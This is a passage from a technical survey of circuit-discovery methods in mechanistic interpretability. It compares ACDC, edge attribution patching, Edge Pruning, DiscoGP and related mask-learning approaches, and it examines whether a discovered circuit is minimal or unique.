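slope for mᵢ = (slope of the loss for the neuron's value) × (hᵢ − rᵢ)

The second factor is the neuron's whole value if we replace that value with zero, but only its deviation from the mean if we replace it with the mean. For neurons like those in Yavuz's capital-city study, the two quantities are about 2.53 and 0.12, so using zero makes the second factor about 21 times as large.

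In the example with h₁ and h₂, suppose the search compares u with its value in the full network, using the squared error, and adds a penalty of 0.1 for each neuron kept. If the two values of each neuron are equally common and independent, the average totals are:

| Neurons kept | Total with zero | Total with mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| h₁ only | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| h₂ only | 0.61 | 0.11 |
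| Neither | 0.51 | 0.23 |

With zero replacement, the best mask keeps both neurons. With the mean, it keeps only h₂, the one that carries the answer.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that, in practice, the subnetwork had to keep more parts to perform well when removed parts were set to zero. The paper attributes this to the residual stream that all parts share, because zeroing an irrelevant part can give later, relevant parts inputs unlike any they normally receive. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), however, zero and mean replacement gave circuits of similar size that contained different parts.

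Even a fully known network has no single correct circuit, because the circuit depends on what replaces the removed connections. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a small transformer built with Tracr, a tool that translates a program into weights. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. The circuit must include this connection if removed connections are set to zero, but not if they take their values from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs.

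A circuit found with one replacement may fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses counterfactual values as replacements. When the removed connections carried means instead, one circuit for completing a program's documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. The choice of replacement can also change conclusions about specialization. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, when the removed parts had resampled values, circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage vanished with zeros and was not statistically significant with means.

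For a single memorized text, the choice of reference texts matters as much as the choice of formula. If a researcher computes a separate mean for each token position from that text alone, every mean equals the neuron's own value and the replacement removes nothing, so the reference texts must include other passages. Li and Janson had a smaller version of this problem, because only their longest sentence reached the last positions and the means there could have been traced to that sentence. They pooled the later positions to avoid this. For a memorized address, means over ordinary text would also remove the information that the passage is an address. Means over other addresses would keep that information and remove more of what is particular to the memorized one.

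## Masking connections to find circuits

A list of neurons or heads does not show which ones use the output of which others. Suppose a mask keeps heads A and B in an early layer and heads C and D in a later one. The list would be the same whether C uses what A adds to the residual stream and D uses what B adds, or C uses both and D uses neither. A mask over heads also has to keep or remove all of a head's uses together. If A supplies a name to C for the behaviour under study and something unrelated to D, a mask over connections can keep the connection from A to C and cut the one from A to D.

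### A transformer as a graph

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to a part is a sum of separate terms:

input to part i = y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + …

Here y₀ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the parts that come before part i. Each term corresponds to a connection, or edge, into part i. Cutting the connection from part j to part i changes yⱼ only in the input to part i, and every other part still receives the original yⱼ.

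If every part can take input from every earlier part, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 connections, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of connections. The usual graph also gives each head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head attends to, and the value input determines what information it moves. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward block. Its graph has 32,491 connections: 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into feed-forward blocks and 157 into the output. CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model for writing code, has about 10.5 times as many heads and feed-forward blocks but 119 times as many connections, or 3.87 million.

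GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which form about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. Methods that mask connections therefore usually treat a whole attention head or feed-forward block as one part.

### Testing connections one by one

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a method called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). The researcher supplies pairs of inputs, such as a sentence about Mary and John and a copy with different names. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the altered copy and measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC keeps the substitution, which removes the connection from the circuit. Otherwise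 it restores the connection.

ACDC tests each connection in the network left by earlier cuts, so it keeps one of two duplicates. But small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would accept 500 cuts that each raise the divergence by 0.005, for a total increase of 2.5.

The main obstacle is time, because the number of tests grows with the number of connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the altered and original values by the slope of the loss at the receiving part's input. EAP shares the weaknesses of the slope-based scores used in pruning.

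Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with their adapted version of subnetwork probing and with a method that scores whole heads. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as performing much worse than ACDC. But both methods removed parts of the network rather than the connections between them, so the comparison did not show whether learning a mask was the weakness.

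### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by learning a mask over the connections themselves. With the model's weights frozen, each step of their method, Edge Pruning, goes as follows:

1. Run the altered input through the full model and store the output ỹⱼ of every part.
2. Draw a hard concrete gate zⱼᵢ for every connection.
3. Run the original input, giving each part i the sum of zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ over all earlier parts j.
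4. Measure the KL divergence between the result and the full model's output, and adjust the gates to reduce it.

An ordinary transformer cannot carry out the third step, because all its parts read from one running total. Suppose head A contributes 3 to one coordinate on the original input and 1 on the altered input, and everything else contributes 10. If the mask keeps the connection from A to B but cuts the one from A to C, B must read 13 and C must read 11. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep a list of all the earlier outputs, which takes extra memory, and compute a separate total for each part.

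They control the circuit's size with a target sparsity and Lagrange multipliers. The target rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so that the search does not cut too much at the start. The search had difficulty reaching high sparsity with gates on the connections alone, so they added a gate on each part's output, which can cut all the connections leaving that part at once. At the end, they round every gate to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off so that the share of connections kept equals the average gate value.

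Edge Pruning was tested on GPT-2 with four datasets covering three tasks: choosing between two names, completing a year, and choosing "he" or "she". Unlike in earlier work, the circuits were evaluated on examples that the search had not used. Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP on the simplest tasks and clearly more faithful on the harder ones. On the name task with 30 sentence templates, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with about 390 connections, while ACDC needed about 1,040.

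A second comparison on the same task fixed the sparsity at 96.6%, or about 1,100 connections, and varied the number of examples:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

At this size, the circuits from ACDC and EAP had a higher divergence than the roughly 0.69 that would come from choosing between the two names at random. ACDC was too slow for the larger dataset. EAP is the obvious choice when time is short and the task is simple, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using it to narrow the search before Edge Pruning.

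Bhaskar and colleagues also cut the connections in each circuit one at a time, once in the circuit and once in the full model. Every cut that affected the full model also affected the circuit. Some cuts had a small effect on the circuit but none on the full model, probably because the full model had a backup that the search had removed. They advise checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit against the full model.

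### Compiled models and CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers that Tracr had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. One program computes the share of x's seen so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly when the cut connections were set to zero. This shows that the search works in a network of two or three layers with an unambiguous answer, but it is weaker evidence about trained models, where several parts may do the same work. The list-reversing model also needed its own training schedule, because the usual one tended to cut too few or too many connections.

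They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". In one setting the prompt contained an instruction, and in the other it contained three solved examples. They found one circuit for each setting and tested both circuits, and the connections they shared, in both settings:

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
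|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit for instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit for examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared by both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit kept fewer than one connection in 2,600 and stayed within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy in its own setting. The connections that the two circuits share make up 62.7% of the smaller one and still work fairly well alone, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism in both settings. However, even in its own setting, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one expression in ten, so the circuits reproduce the model less closely than the similar accuracies suggest.

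Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 1,120 processor-hours, while a search in GPT-2 took about 45 minutes on one. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small fragment of the result, in which one head attends from an operator ("and" or "or") to the token before it, and a later head attends from the next operand back to the operator and reads the first head's output. The two heads might compute the value of the expression, but the researchers have not confirmed this. A list of heads would have included both without showing that one reads from the other.

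### Masking weights and connections together

Edge Pruning leaves every weight inside a kept part in place, even if the behaviour needs only a few of them. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which masks single weights and connections together. Each mask value starts as a smoothed coin flip, which the method rounds to 0 or 1 before running the network. A straight-through estimator supplies the slope. The objective has three terms:

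minimize  F + λ_c · C + λ_s · (share of weights kept + share of connections kept)

F is the circuit's loss on the full model's answers. C measures how far the network without the circuit is from giving every possible answer the same probability. C therefore penalizes a search that leaves a working duplicate outside the circuit.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. For the choice between two names, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

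| Method | Weights kept | Connections kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mask over weights | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, connections only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

In this test, the weight mask based on subnetwork probing did far better than ACDC, reversing the earlier result. But ACDC had chosen its connections while replacing the values of the removed ones with values from altered sentences, so the table shows only that its connections are not enough when everything else is set to zero. It does not show that ACDC found the wrong connections, and removing ACDC's circuit did reduce the model to guessing.

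Yu and colleagues argue that replacing a masked connection's values with zeros is a stricter test than replacing them with values from an altered input, which they say leaves too much information in place. On the name task, the values passing along a connection had a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and altered sentences, where 1 means the same direction. A high similarity is unsurprising when the sentences differ only in a name. It does not show how much information about the name remains, which is the information the altered sentence is meant to remove.

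A circuit with few weights can still be complex. The mask over weights removed over 98% of them, yet 93.6% of the heads and feed-forward blocks kept at least some weights, and every connection stayed open. DiscoGP kept only 17.3% of the connections. The control on an untrained network is particularly important when masking weights, because there are so many to choose from.

DiscoGP's connection masks overlapped more than its weight masks on two related tasks. The tasks were to make pronouns such as "themselves" or "herself" agree with the subject in number and in gender, respectively. The two circuits shared 18.3% of their combined connections but only 0.9% of their combined weights. Yu and colleagues suggest that the connections carry out a similar procedure while the weights hold the different information each task needs. Bayazit and colleagues found that weight masks can also differ between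 two runs on the same data, so some of the difference between the two tasks' weights may come from the search.

### Masks over activations

Gates can also be deterministic. *Circuit Compositions* applies continuous sparsification to the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, with one mask value for each coordinate that a block adds to the residual stream. These coordinates differ from the neurons discussed so far because each one combines the output of the whole block. The model was a small transformer trained on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols.

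The main experiments replaced the masked coordinates with mean values. Every circuit scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on its own operation, where 1 means identical output probabilities. The largest circuit, which puts the second of two strings in front of the first, kept 39% of the coordinates. The method also recovered all the relevant neurons in models that Tracr compiled from four of the operations. It does not require the rest of the network to fail at the operation, so a circuit may leave out duplicate components.

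Two circuits can look alike because their operations produce much of the same output. When the circuit for copying was tested on swapping, it scored 0.64 over the whole string, because most symbols stay where they are in both operations. It scored 0.01 on the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, because it was still copying.

The union of two circuits could sometimes do something that neither did alone. The circuits for repeating and reversing a string both failed at repeating only its last symbol, but their union managed it 78% of the time. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extracted 39 DiscoGP circuits from the speech model HuBERT, one for each vowel or consonant, and found unions less reliable. When they merged the masks of two circuits, the denser circuit tended to dominate, and weights that helped one could harm the other. They then rescaled the masks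 and shared only the matrices that did not hurt either circuit. The resulting system transcribed 64.8% of short syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately.

### Blocks, heads and neurons at once

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, went back to masking parts, but at several sizes in a single search. They put hard concrete gates on whole attention and feed-forward blocks, on heads, and on single coordinates inside them. Closing the gate of a block removes everything in it. Each kind of part has its own penalty, with a low one for whole blocks so that the search does not remove them too readily. Removed parts take their values from an altered input. For GPT-2, this needs about 55,000 gates, and the results were:

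| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | Feed-forward blocks kept, of 12 | Feed-forward neurons kept, of 36,864 | KL from full model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 21 | 12 | 24,564 | 0.608 |
| Pronouns | 37 | 3 | 1,333 | 0.491 |
| Years | 28 | 5 | 4,570 | 0.006 |

The paper's summary lists 12,300 neurons as kept for the name task, but its counts for each layer show that this is the number removed, so the search kept two-thirds of the neurons. The pronoun circuit is much more selective, keeping only 80 of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer's feed-forward block. A mask over connections would have kept or cut the output of the whole block.

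The new method kept fewer heads than Edge Pruning on both tasks, but it was more faithful only on the years task. There it kept 28 heads to Edge Pruning's 74, with a divergence of 0.006 compared with 0.039. On the names task it kept 21 heads to Edge Pruning's 41, with a divergence of 0.60 compared with 0.36. The names circuit still preferred the right name about as strongly as the full model did, so its predictions must differ from the full model's in other ways.

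The method used 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 33.4 for Edge Pruning and 72.8 for EAP, because it does not store a separate stream for each part. The first version of *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* claimed a saving of five to ten times, while the version accepted for a 2026 conference claims at least three. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not show which of the remaining parts exchange information.

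### Learned masks on a shared benchmark

Most of these papers compare methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues gives every method the same tasks, models and altered inputs. Its main comparison included one learned mask, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which Li and Janson had developed. These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
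|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact effect of each connection alone | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over whole parts | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| UGS, learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

UGS was competitive on the name task but clearly behind on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory for the two larger models. EAP with integrated gradients did best on average. Measuring the exact effect of each connection alone did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps partly because the researchers could only run it on fewer examples. Considering many connections together, as UGS does, did not guarantee the best result either.

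Circuits made of whole parts scored poorly partly because the benchmark measures size by counting all the outgoing connections of each part kept, so they cannot be as sparse as circuits chosen connection by connection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also points out that the benchmark's parts are whole heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than neurons, so the ranking may not hold for searches over neurons.

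In the 2025 competition based on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, entrants did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. A learned mask has since taken first place. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn one score for each part or connection and draw a different circuit size k at every training step. The mask is

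mᵢ = sigmoid(scoreᵢ + c)

where the program chooses c so that the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a size of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a size of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. One search therefore ranks the connections for circuits of every size and needs no sparsity penalty. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step gives, on average, a version of the integrated gradients scores. Further steps can then correct those scores by taking into account how the connections work together.

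Their method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score must be the circuit performance ratio (CPR), since higher is better. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model did. The method trains circuits to favour the right answer, so the score is not evidence that they reproduce the model.

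Arora and colleagues criticize the measure themselves. The preference has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others, and half the area under the curve comes from circuits that keep at least half the connections. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method was the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the unit. Two older kinds of learned mask, when trained at a single sparsity, did worse than a simple slope-based score. They improved when trained at many sparsities, but this took about 50 times as much computation as the new method, and they still did not match it.

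### Choosing what to mask

For GPT-2, the four units compare as follows:

| Unit | Number | What a mask over it can show | What it misses |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Weights | 85 million, without the token tables | Which part of a neuron's or head's computation matters | The route, since almost every part stays connected |
| Neurons | 36,864 | Which features in a feed-forward block matter | Which later parts read them |
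| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 156 | Roughly where in the network the work happens | Separate functions inside one part |
| Connections between heads and blocks | 32,491 | Which part reads from which | Which neurons or weights inside a part matter |

The best unit to mask depends on the question. A developer who wants to delete a memorized address may only need a set of neurons or weights to remove, but a researcher who wants to know how the model retrieves the address needs the connections. However, Edge Pruning and ACDC work best when every input has an altered copy that matches it token by token. Swapping a name in a template is easy, but it is much less clear how to alter a memorized paragraph.

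Haider and colleagues suggest searching for parts first and connections afterwards. Their name circuit keeps 21 heads and 12 blocks, which by their conversion have about 1,060 possible connections among them, so a second search would have to mask only those instead of 32,491. The risk is that the first search may remove a part that a search over connections would have shown to be important.

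## Whether the subnetwork found is the only one

Researchers often infer from "this small set of parts preserves the behaviour" that "the behaviour is located in these parts". That inference needs two further premises. The first is that no very different set of about the same size would preserve the behaviour equally well. Otherwise the search could just as easily have returned that other set, as with the two duplicate neurons. The second is that the set still works on inputs the search did not use, and after any further training of the model.

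### A search that stops too early

Many searches remove one part at a time and stop when every further removal does damage. It is tempting to conclude that the behaviour needs everything that is left. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small counterexample. For an input x between 0 and 1, three nodes v₁, v₂ and v₃ all equal x, and the network computes

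output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x

Setting the removed nodes to zero gives:

| Nodes kept | Output | Same as the full network? |
|---|---:|---|
| v₁, v₂ and v₃ | x | Yes |
| v₁ and v₂ | 0 | No |
| v₁ and v₃ | 2x | No |
| v₂ and v₃ | 0 | No |
| v₁ | x | Yes |
| v₂ | −x | No |
| v₃ | x | Yes |

Removing any one node spoils the output, so the search keeps all three. Yet v₁ alone reproduces the function, and so does v₃ alone. A researcher would have to remove two nodes at once to find this out. The same happens with mean replacement if the inputs are spread evenly. Each mean is then 0.5, removing any one node still spoils the output, and v₁ or v₃ alone still gives x.

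Learning all the mask values together helps only from some starting points. Suppose each node is kept with its own probability, and the loss is the average squared error. Removing one node from the full set raises this loss by 1/3, the average of x². If every node starts with a probability of 1 and the penalty λ is below 1/3, gradient descent keeps all three nodes. If every node starts with a probability of one half, gradient descent can end with v₁ alone or v₃ alone, and finding one of these subnetworks doesn't show that the other exists.

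### What a guarantee of minimality covers

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" for a circuit that works:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one part whose removal breaks it.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of parts breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any circuit that works.

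The three nodes in the first example are together locally minimal but not subset-minimal. A second example shows that a subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest. Suppose a network should output x₂ and combines its nodes by exclusive-or (XOR). One node supplies x₂, another x₁, and a third x₁ XOR x₂. The second and third nodes together give x₂, but neither does so alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. It is not the smallest circuit, because the first node alone gives x₂.

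Removing parts one at a time always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The three-node network lacks this property, called monotonicity, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₃ together give 2x. Hadad and colleagues guarantee monotonicity by using a stricter test. A circuit passes only if its output stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, even when the removed parts are set to any values they take over a region at least as large. Their proof also assumes that the values of different parts can occur in any combination. Under these conditions, putting a part back cannot increase the worst error, because the part's real value was already among the replacements tested.

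Fewer circuits pass the stricter test. If the removed nodes in the three-node network can each take any value from 0 to 1 independently, v₁ alone gives x − z₂ + z₃, which can differ from x by as much as 1. Every other smaller set can be off by at least as much. For any tolerance below 1, only the full set passes, so the search was right to stop there. The guarantee comes from ruling out the smaller sets that passed when removed nodes were set to zero.

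Hadad and colleagues also look for the smallest circuit using "blocking sets", groups of parts whose removal leaves no working circuit. The two duplicate neurons form a blocking set together, but neither does alone. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and under monotonicity, a smallest set of parts that meets this requirement is a smallest circuit. Listing only the small blocking sets gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. The method can establish how small a circuit can be, but not that only one circuit has that size, since a circuit can use either duplicate neuron.

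The experiments used small image classifiers and software that proves properties of networks. For handwritten digits, a search that checked only sample images took 0.3 seconds and kept 12.6 neurons on average. Its robustness, the rate at which a circuit agreed with the model throughout a small region around the images, was 19.2%. The certified search took 612 seconds and kept 15.8 neurons, with a robustness of 100%. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so researchers studying large language models still have to rely on sampled inputs.

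### Networks small enough to check every circuit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list all the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR perfectly. Its 18 connections form 262,144 possible subsets. Many different circuits within the network computed XOR without error.

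Méloux and colleagues also tested whether researchers could agree on what a circuit does. For a single circuit, they found several ways to assign logical operations to the neurons, all consistent with the neurons' values. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate results. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "first only" and "second only". They tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places. They tested each match by changing an intermediate result in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and comparing the outputs.

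Causal tests did not single out one explanation, even when the researchers could check every candidate. But XOR has only four pairs of inputs, so a circuit needs only four right answers. Testing a behaviour with many varied inputs would rule out more candidates. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers might accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network's behaviour.

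### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP to find a circuit of connections for choosing between two names, then ran the search again with an added penalty on every connection the first circuit had used. They set all removed connections to zero:

| Circuit | Connections kept | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
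|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either one. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, but still very small. On eight other language tasks, the overlap between the two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91.3% accurate.

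Surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the model does no better than guessing once circuit A is removed, even though 93% of circuit B's connections remain and B works perfectly alone. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or connections outside both circuits may interfere with B once A is gone, as v₃ interferes with v₁ in the three-node network. Removing just the 96 connections from the full model would help decide between these explanations. Either way, a model's failure without a circuit does not show that the circuit was the only one.

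Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for each task. On the name task, circuits from different random starting points averaged 987 connections, and only 20 connections appeared in every circuit. With the penalty on overlap, the circuits averaged 929 connections and shared 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The 20 circuits may still share a common core. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common to all 20, but these share 11, which scored over 90% on the task by themselves. Counting only the connections found in every run also makes any core look smaller as more runs are added. A connection that each search finds with a probability of 90% has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

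Chen and colleagues tested subsets of the 11 connections and found a circuit of three with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the token vectors to the first feed-forward block, then to one head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Removing any two of the three connections from the full model lowered accuracy to about 31%, but removing any one left it at 99.8% or higher, so testing connections one at a time would have missed their importance.

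When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. When they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, it did find circuits without the three connections. They take this as evidence against even a small essential core. The result shows that the model can handle each group without those connections, but the search found no good replacement for them across both groups together, so the evidence against a core is weaker for the task as a whole.

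### How the objective affects the number of solutions

The overlap between circuits also depends on what the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from several random starting points with two losses. When the loss compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word with the full model's, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for the name task was 34.0%. When the loss rewarded only the right answer, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. For completing a program's documentation, the lowest overlaps were 34.4% and 10.9%. Circuit size does not explain the difference on the name task, because random circuits that small would overlap by less than 1%.

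A stricter target thus leaves fewer circuits to choose from. Chen and colleagues suspect that this stability comes from keeping connections that serve the rest of the output rather than the choice of name. If so, two circuits may agree partly because they share connections unrelated to the behaviour. Those connections are still relevant to a study of how the model produces its actual output.

Other choices also affect the result. ACDC tests the heads within each layer in an arbitrary order, and changing the order produced circuits that averaged 353 connections but had only 174 in common. EAP gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences.

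Whether a circuit is unique can depend on how much loss of performance is permitted, so a claim of uniqueness needs to include that limit. *ApproxBrain* (2026) examines a network constrained by a map of real neural connections. At a limit of 0.05, a published circuit was the only certified smallest one among those the search found. Two alternatives lost 0.078 and 0.090, so at a limit of 0.10 there were at least three sufficient sets of 148 or 149 neurons.

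Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that many different subnetworks would work. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from the connections, there are so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must have nearly the same sum. The small difference between their sums does not change the answer if the right word leads by a clear margin.

Proofs of the strong lottery ticket hypothesis use a similar argument for random networks. The argument therefore also allows a less favourable explanation of the results, in which the search assembles a working sum from connections that the model does not use together. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits they found are all active in normal operation, but a connection can be active without belonging to a set that works as a unit. Repeating the search on GPT-2 with random weights would be a useful control.

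### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits can also have different connections but carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, based on how common they were in the training text, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers matched the bands for word length and avoided capital letters, so that frequency was the main difference. They ran three ACDC searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

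The circuits varied for at least three reasons:

- Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger.
- Searches within the same band also gave different circuits when they used fresh samples of words.
- Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of about two or three.

These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped on the others. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between prompts from different bands also suggested that the model represented the bands in the same way. Moving the threshold changed how well circuits transferred between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. A smaller experiment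 on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects gave the same pattern.

This negative result is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the method correctly found that the rules' circuits differed in both connections and function. In the copying experiment, the smallest advantage for a circuit's own band that the method could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026 in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, so smaller differences may have gone unnoticed.

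The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. When testing a circuit, some studies keep every outgoing connection from any part it uses, not just the selected ones. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits tested this way may seem equally good because the test restores many of the connections that the search removed.

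This result and that of Chen and colleagues, who added a penalty to reduce the overlap between circuits, can both be true. Ordinary searches can find circuits that share a small core, which does most of the computation, while a penalized search finds less common circuits. Two circuits can also work equally well on every band but use different steps. The swaps of internal values are better evidence that the steps are the same, but the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a single part.

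### Separate neurons that change one answer

Yavuz tested whether small groups of neurons were unique by measuring all their subsets. In his second study, the model had to combine two facts. One question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. If the model then preferred Simba to Scar, he counted the answer as flipped. He tried this with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

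| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each flipped it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

"Separate" here means that the two subsets shared no neurons. Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was usually larger than necessary. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough for Qwen3-1.7B, seven for Gemma-3-1B, and eight for Llama-3.2-1B.

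Separate subsets were more common when the margin between the right answer and the alternative was small, which Yavuz used as a measure of low confidence. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so he treats the pattern as exploratory.

Simple addition could explain much of why separate groups of neurons can each flip the answer. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well, although the actual effect was somewhat smaller. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each flip it. If the margin starts at 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. If effects add this way,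 finding separate groups shows only that all the neurons together lower the margin by much more than a flip requires, not that the model has two mechanisms for combining the facts.

The experiment could also miss alternatives outside the 12 selected neurons, so its counts do not measure how many groups exist in the whole model. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their effect on the margin and did not check what text the model would generate with them. The four-neuron subsets that he did check this way, for the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, all shared the same two neurons. A group's effect carried over to rephrased versions of the same question but was much weaker on other questions, so the neurons found for one question do not explain how the model combines facts in general.

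### Inputs beyond the data used for the mask

Two subnetworks can make the same predictions on all the data used to find them and behave differently on other data. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then froze the model and used hard concrete gates to learn masks over its heads and feed-forward blocks, replacing the output of each masked component with its mean. The loss compared each subnetwork's predictions with the full model's.

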